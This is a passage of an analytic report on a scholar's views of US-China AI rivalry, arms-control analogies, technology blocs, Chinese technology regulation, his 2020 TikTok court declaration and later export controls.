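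Weber does not seem to have applied any of this to AI, and the 2018 essay mentions neither the Cold War nor arms control, so the comparison is not his. Conditional restraint requires each side to see whether the other is holding back. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and radar stations, but AI is much harder to observe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

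Joint custodianship of AI would be difficult too. During the Cold War, it rested on a stalemate, which the superpowers reached once each could retaliate after any attack. Allison looked for an equivalent in AI and could not find one.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which leading states and companies would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies that refused to join might lose access to lucrative markets. This may be the closest thing to joint custodianship that is possible with AI. It would also raise Weber's concern about the rest of the world again, because the leaders would write the standards that everyone else had to meet.

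### Talks and alliances in 2026

The United States and China began to discuss AI more seriously in 2026, after a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and President Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House was slower to announce it, although Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

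The two governments also adopted a new phrase for their relationship, "constructive strategic stability", according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026). In the Cold War, "strategic stability" meant a nuclear balance in which neither side had a reason to strike first. The two governments are therefore using the language of arms control again, though not necessarily practising it. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised against a deal modelled on arms control. They wanted technical experts to exchange good practice on shared problems such as cybersecurity and unreliable systems, and to leave export controls off the agenda.

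In July the two governments were planning a first round of talks for September, before Xi's planned visit to the United States on the 24th, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The agenda was to cover the risks of increasingly powerful models and tensions over AI competition. An agreement to talk does not limit what either country may build, so it falls well short of the restraint that Weber studied. It is also consistent with the arms-race framing, since Allison wanted the United States both to win and to explore limits with China.

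Weber's forecast about alliances has more support. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology. That December, the United States, Japan, South Korea and other partners signed the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains.

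Both powers are clearly recruiting other countries, but it is less clear that those countries are choosing sides, because a government can sign a partnership with Beijing and still buy American models. In a memo published by Stanford FSI, Carnegie and Stanford researchers describe emerging economies and middle powers as increasingly important partners, customers and suppliers. They think America's lead gives it only a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how AI spreads. This supports Weber's view that technology sharing is important, but one would not expect the opportunity to shrink if the leaders were extending their lead at an increasing rate.

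The followers might also work together, an option Weber leaves out. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* urges middle powers to build their own new institutions. It mentions the "CERN model", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries pool money, share infrastructure and jointly oversee dangerous technologies.

Weber has apparently said nothing in public about the AI rivalry since 2020. Noema's author page lists three essays by him from 2020 to 2022, on governments' performance in the pandemic, on protecting the internet for future generations, and on blockchain and the metaverse.

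## What did he say about separating US and Chinese technology?

Weber does not seem to have published a general argument for or against decoupling. He wrote about parts of it: China's rules for foreign technology companies, how multinational firms should organise themselves, and the American attempt to ban TikTok. He was sceptical of national security claims from both governments, although he criticised the American claims as an expert for TikTok's side in court.

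### Four Chinese policies

Ahmed and Weber thought the drafting of China's cybersecurity law, which took effect in June 2017, had a lot in common with three earlier cases, though many observers saw the law as an unprecedented obstacle for foreign firms. They compared each case to a play in three acts. In the first, the government proposes a sweeping and rather vague law in the name of national security, and foreign companies protest, followed by their governments. In the second, Beijing suspends or postpones the law without repealing it, Western media report a victory for free trade, and the pressure fades. In the third, when people are paying attention to something else, officials pass a modified version and enforce part of it. Companies end up with milder rules than they had feared, but the rules add up over the years.

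Most of the details below come from Laskai and Segal's *The Encryption Debate in China* (2019). WAPI was a Chinese alternative to the ordinary Wi-Fi standard, and Green Dam was a program that filtered web content.

| Case | First proposal | Retreat | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption rules, 1999 | State approval for every product that uses encryption, with an effective ban on foreign ones | In 2000 the government exempted products such as laptops and phones, where encryption is a secondary function | The approval system; regulators fined Hewlett-Packard in 2005 over an unapproved security chip |
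| WAPI, 2003–2004 | Every wireless device sold in China must run WAPI | Beijing dropped the requirement after Washington threatened a case at the World Trade Organization | Apple and Dell later sold phones that supported both standards |
| Green Dam, 2009 | Manufacturers must supply the filter with every new computer | The ministry postponed the rule a day before the deadline | Schools and internet cafes still had to install it |
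| Cybersecurity law, 2017 | Firms must store data in China, and operators of "critical" systems may buy only approved equipment | Nearly two years later, regulators had not said which industries were critical | The law itself, in force since June 2017 |

Ahmed and Weber argue that economic aims outweighed security. Part of their evidence is that the 1999 rules covered businesses but not government ministries, whose secrets a security law would normally protect first. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Laskai and Segal note that the military and the Communist Party use separate encryption systems, so the government may have had less need to include them.

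The economic motive is clearer for WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with approved Chinese vendors, which stood to collect licence fees and might have learned the manufacturers' designs. Intel said it would stop shipping a chip that, by one estimate, was in half of China's laptops.

The argument is weakest for the law that prompted the study. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely American agencies spied on electronic communications. Laskai and Segal agree that economic aims drove the early rules, but think the revelations made Chinese leaders considerably more worried about relying on foreign suppliers. The economic and security motives are also hard to separate. In testimony to the USCC, Webster said that security and development together push China towards its own core technologies. He thought other countries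 could influence this effort but not stop it.

China's rules did not always get stricter either. ECIPE's *China's Technology Protectionism and Its Non-negotiable Rationales* counted 76 Chinese restrictions on digital trade, 54 of them introduced after 2007, which fits the idea of slow accumulation. But Beijing later loosened its rules on commercial encryption considerably, including for foreign firms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

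Weber and his co-authors, including Stanton, also questioned Washington's stated reason for blocking a Chinese investor from buying a semiconductor company in 2017. The decision was officially about national security, but they pointed out that it could also help American industry compete.

### Regional blocs

Weber had doubted for some time that other countries would keep organising their economies around the United States. *A World Without the West* (Barma, 2007), which Weber and Ely Ratner co-wrote with Barma, suggested that rising powers such as China, India and Russia could deepen their ties with one another and go around the West. Scholars and officials usually assumed that such countries had to either join the international system built on American rules or challenge it. Trade was part of the evidence. A speaker at the Carnegie Council's *The Rise of the Rest II* (2008) summarised Weber's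 point as being that economic activity among non-Western countries was growing faster than their business with the West.

Weber (2019) set out the later version of this idea in *Bloc by Bloc*. He expected the United States, China and possibly the European Union to write the main sets of rules. Every other country would choose which set to follow, and might not choose its neighbour's. The result would be neither a single world market nor a return to separate national economies. Companies had become used to designing a product in one country, buying parts in a second, assembling it in a third and selling it everywhere. According to the publisher's description, Weber thought protectionism, disputes over data and disagreements about who sets standards were making this harder.

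The description does not explain in detail why he expected blocs instead of isolated nations. Market size is one plausible reason. Google or Huawei might redesign a product to satisfy the European Union, but would probably leave a small country that demanded its own version. A small country therefore gains more by adopting a large market's rules than by writing its own.

Weber recommended that firms build a complete, semi-independent organisation in each region. A company that makes driverless cars, for example, might need separate data storage, engineers and lawyers in the United States, China and Europe. This is expensive because the company does much of the work three times. If data cannot cross borders, each team also learns only from the cars in its own region, which weakens the feedback loop that Weber's 2018 argument depends on. He thought a world of blocs could be more prosperous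 than the old one, but also riskier. Two well-known political scientists, Janice Stein and Abraham Newman, endorsed the book for its publisher, though neither said in the endorsement whether the forecast was likely to come true.

*Digital Disintegration*, a more recent academic article on AI, describes a similar idea called "techno-blocs". These are selective alliances in which governments try to limit the power of private firms by bringing the companies that own AI infrastructure under state-led rules. In *Bloc by Bloc*, governments make the rules and firms have to adapt to them, so Weber may have underestimated how far firms' own power would drive governments into blocs.

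The separation has been less tidy than the book's title suggests. A conference report from Harvard Kennedy School (2026) describes some markets as partly separated, with supply chains still intertwined but increasingly regulated. It describes others as still global, but accounting for a shrinking share of the trade that governments consider strategically sensitive. The report also finds that Southeast Asian countries are losing room to make their own policy. This fits Weber's expectation that a few large powers would write the rules, but his picture of countries choosing among them looks a little optimistic.

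### The TikTok declaration

President Trump's order of 6 August 2020 gave two reasons for banning TikTok: the Chinese government might obtain Americans' data and use it for blackmail or espionage, and it might use the app's recommendation algorithm to censor videos or spread propaganda. The companies' lawyers asked Weber to assess these reasons.

Weber first pointed out that nobody can prove a computer system is free of risk. Security specialists instead identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level at a reasonable cost, so he compared TikTok's precautions with those of other companies. TikTok encrypted American users' data and stored it separately. A security team in the United States held the keys, and ByteDance employees needed the team's approval to see any of it. Weber considered this consistent with industry best practice, but he relied on a statement by TikTok's chief security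 officer and other company material, and did not report any tests of his own.

On the algorithm, he concluded that there was no evidence that TikTok was, or would become, a propaganda tool of the Chinese government. Other platforms also removed huge amounts of content. YouTube, for example, took down more than 11 million videos in three months of 2020. He praised TikTok's plan to let outside experts examine its code and watch its moderators at work.

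One of his examples supports the other side almost as well. ByteDance owned BaBe, a news app in Indonesia. A source told Reuters that a team in Beijing had improperly influenced which articles the app removed, including some critical of the Chinese government. BaBe said it had followed its own terms and Indonesian law. Weber emphasised that articles on the restricted topics were available by mid-2020, and took this as a sign that moderation improves in response to complaints. But if the source was right, ByteDance's headquarters had done in Indonesia roughly what American officials feared it would do in the United States.

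Weber concluded that there was "no evident national security rationale" for a TikTok ban, and that it was arbitrary to punish one company for problems that the whole industry shared. He preferred the safeguards that the companies had proposed to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, because he believed these would give officials more control over TikTok than they had over its competitors.

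He was not alone in objecting to the choice of target. Jen Golbeck, a social media researcher, called the focus on the data collection of just two apps misguided in the University of Maryland's *Clock's Ticking Until TikTok Ban*. (Trump had issued a similar order against WeChat.)

The main argument against Weber is about ownership. Huq (2025) explains in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* that Congress later singled out TikTok because it considered Chinese ownership a source of risks that American companies did not pose. Restricting access to data can stop a dishonest engineer, but it offers much less protection if a government orders the company's owner to change the restrictions. Weber's comparison with Yahoo and Equifax, which had suffered breaches of millions of user records, does not address such an order. He did point out that many multinationals have engineers in China who could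 leak data, but those companies' headquarters are not subject to Chinese orders in the same way.

The concern about the algorithm is similar. Ohio University's *Banning TikTok* (2025) cites fears that the Chinese Communist Party could control what users see, suppress dissent or spread disinformation. A lack of evidence that it has done so is only partly reassuring, because a government might save such a tool for a crisis. But this reasoning could justify banning almost any popular Chinese product that learns from its users.

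### The courts, Congress and TikTok's new owners

Judge Carl Nichols blocked the removal of TikTok from American app stores on 27 September 2020, four days after the court received Weber's declaration. The president had relied on an emergency powers law that does not let him restrict personal communications or "informational materials", and Nichols thought the ban probably did both. He also wrote that the government had ample evidence that China posed a threat in general, but less substantial evidence that TikTok did. In December he blocked the rest of the ban, partly because the Commerce Department had failed to consider obvious alternatives. Weber's last point was similar, but the rulings did not depend on his view of the security risk. President Biden withdrew Trump's order in 2021.

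Later reporting made TikTok's assurances look less reliable. In June 2022 Emily Baker-White of BuzzFeed News reported that recordings of more than 80 internal meetings indicated that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data in 2021 and early 2022. That December, ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained data about American journalists while trying to find out who was leaking information to them. These disclosures show that ByteDance employees could misuse the data despite the company's controls, to which Weber had given a lot of weight. They do not prove that he described the rules of 2020 incorrectly, or that the Chinese government received any data.

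In April 2024 Congress passed a law, with support from both parties, that gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The justices relied on the risk to users' data and did not decide whether fear of propaganda would have been enough. They also rejected the argument that Congress could not single out TikTok, citing its size, the sensitive data it collects and China's potential control over it. Weber had made a version of that argument in 2020, though about a presidential order rather than a law.

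The ruling did not settle whether a ban was wise. Victor Shih, a specialist on Chinese politics, considered a ban fair but thought some lawmakers' fears were exaggerated, according to UC San Diego's *TikTok ban is 'fair game,' says expert on Chinese business and government*. Jenna Leventoff of the American Civil Liberties Union told a panel that she had seen no evidence of a real threat, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

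TikTok went offline in the United States for several hours on 18 January 2025 and returned after President-elect Trump promised to delay the ban, according to American University's *National Security and the TikTok Ban* (2025). Trump then told the attorney general not to enforce the ban for 75 days, as the Quincy Institute notes, and extended the delay several times.

A new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. The venture stores American users' data on Oracle's systems and uses it to retrain the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses from ByteDance. In effect, TikTok became a good example of the semi-independent regional organisation that Weber recommended in *Bloc by Bloc*, though only because Congress forced a sale.

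### Was he consistent about data?

In 2018, Weber wrote that countries were right to worry about data crossing their borders. In 2020, he saw no security case for banning an app that collected data from tens of millions of Americans.

The two positions are compatible if the 2018 worry was about economic development and the 2020 question was about espionage and propaganda. American TikTok users resemble the exporters of raw data he had worried about, because they supply data that a Chinese company used until 2026 to improve a product it sold back to advertisers and viewers in the United States. His theory therefore offered an economic argument for restricting TikTok. He did not discuss that argument in the declaration, which covered only the two reasons in Trump's order, and he explicitly left aside whether social media companies collect too much information.

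Still, the declaration is in some tension with the 2018 essay, in which Weber wrote that countries would pursue growth and security together and that rivals might corrupt the data behind one another's algorithms. Someone who expects this has some reason to worry when a rival country's company runs a popular learning system, even if the company follows good security practice.

He also distinguished concern about data from hostility to trade. In a late 2018 post for Cambridge University Press, *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence 'arms race'?*, he wrote that treating data flows as a zero-sum game was "just as wrong" as assuming that they benefit everyone. The think tank New America uses "techno-nationalism" for an American school of thought that sees competition with China as largely zero-sum. Weber had applied the word to China, but he also disagreed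 with techno-nationalism in this American sense.

Data localisation is one way to act on the concern without banning a particular company. Stanton and colleagues argue that China's 2017 law effectively prevented foreign companies from using Chinese data to serve customers elsewhere, so it worked rather like an export ban on a raw material. But a country that keeps its data at home still needs the engineers and computers to use them. In 2018 Weber listed localisation among the choices countries faced, and did not say which countries should adopt it.

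### Export controls and the bloc forecast

Weber wrote *Bloc by Bloc* before export controls became central to AI policy. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. The US government has loosened and tightened the rules several times since.

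These controls support Weber's view that a single world market was breaking up, but they work differently from the competing standards in his book. A company can usually meet different standards by making different versions of a product, but no redesign lets Nvidia sell China the level of performance that the controls ban. A regional subsidiary doesn't help either, because the American rules still apply to the technology abroad.

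Controls also limit other countries' freedom to choose a bloc. A Dutch or Japanese company that depends on American technology may have to follow Washington's rules even if its own government prefers to stay neutral. The US-China Business Council's *Assessing the US-China Tech Competition* adds that customers around the world have trouble planning because the rules may change with each administration.

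Supporters think the controls have worked. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former White House official, says the race would be much closer without them. He thinks China has excellent engineers, plenty of electricity and enough capital, so hardware is its main weakness. Participants in the Hoover Institution's *Cyber Wars* were less certain after a Chinese company produced an unexpectedly strong open model in early 2025. But China might have advanced even faster with more chips, so that model does not show that the controls failed.

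China published its own draft restrictions on exports of AI technology in October 2026. Whether such controls push the world towards blocs depends on what they restrict. If foreigners could no longer use Chinese models, other countries might have to choose between Chinese and American AI. If the controls covered only the underlying technology, Chinese companies could keep competing for customers abroad. A company in Brazil could then use a Chinese model for one task and an American one for another without its government choosing a side.

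The draft may change before it becomes final, as the encryption and wireless rules did. The pattern Ahmed and Weber found applies only loosely here, because they studied limits on foreign companies selling in China, not limits on Chinese companies selling abroad. This time Chinese developers have the most to lose, and they may object more quietly than Microsoft or Intel did.
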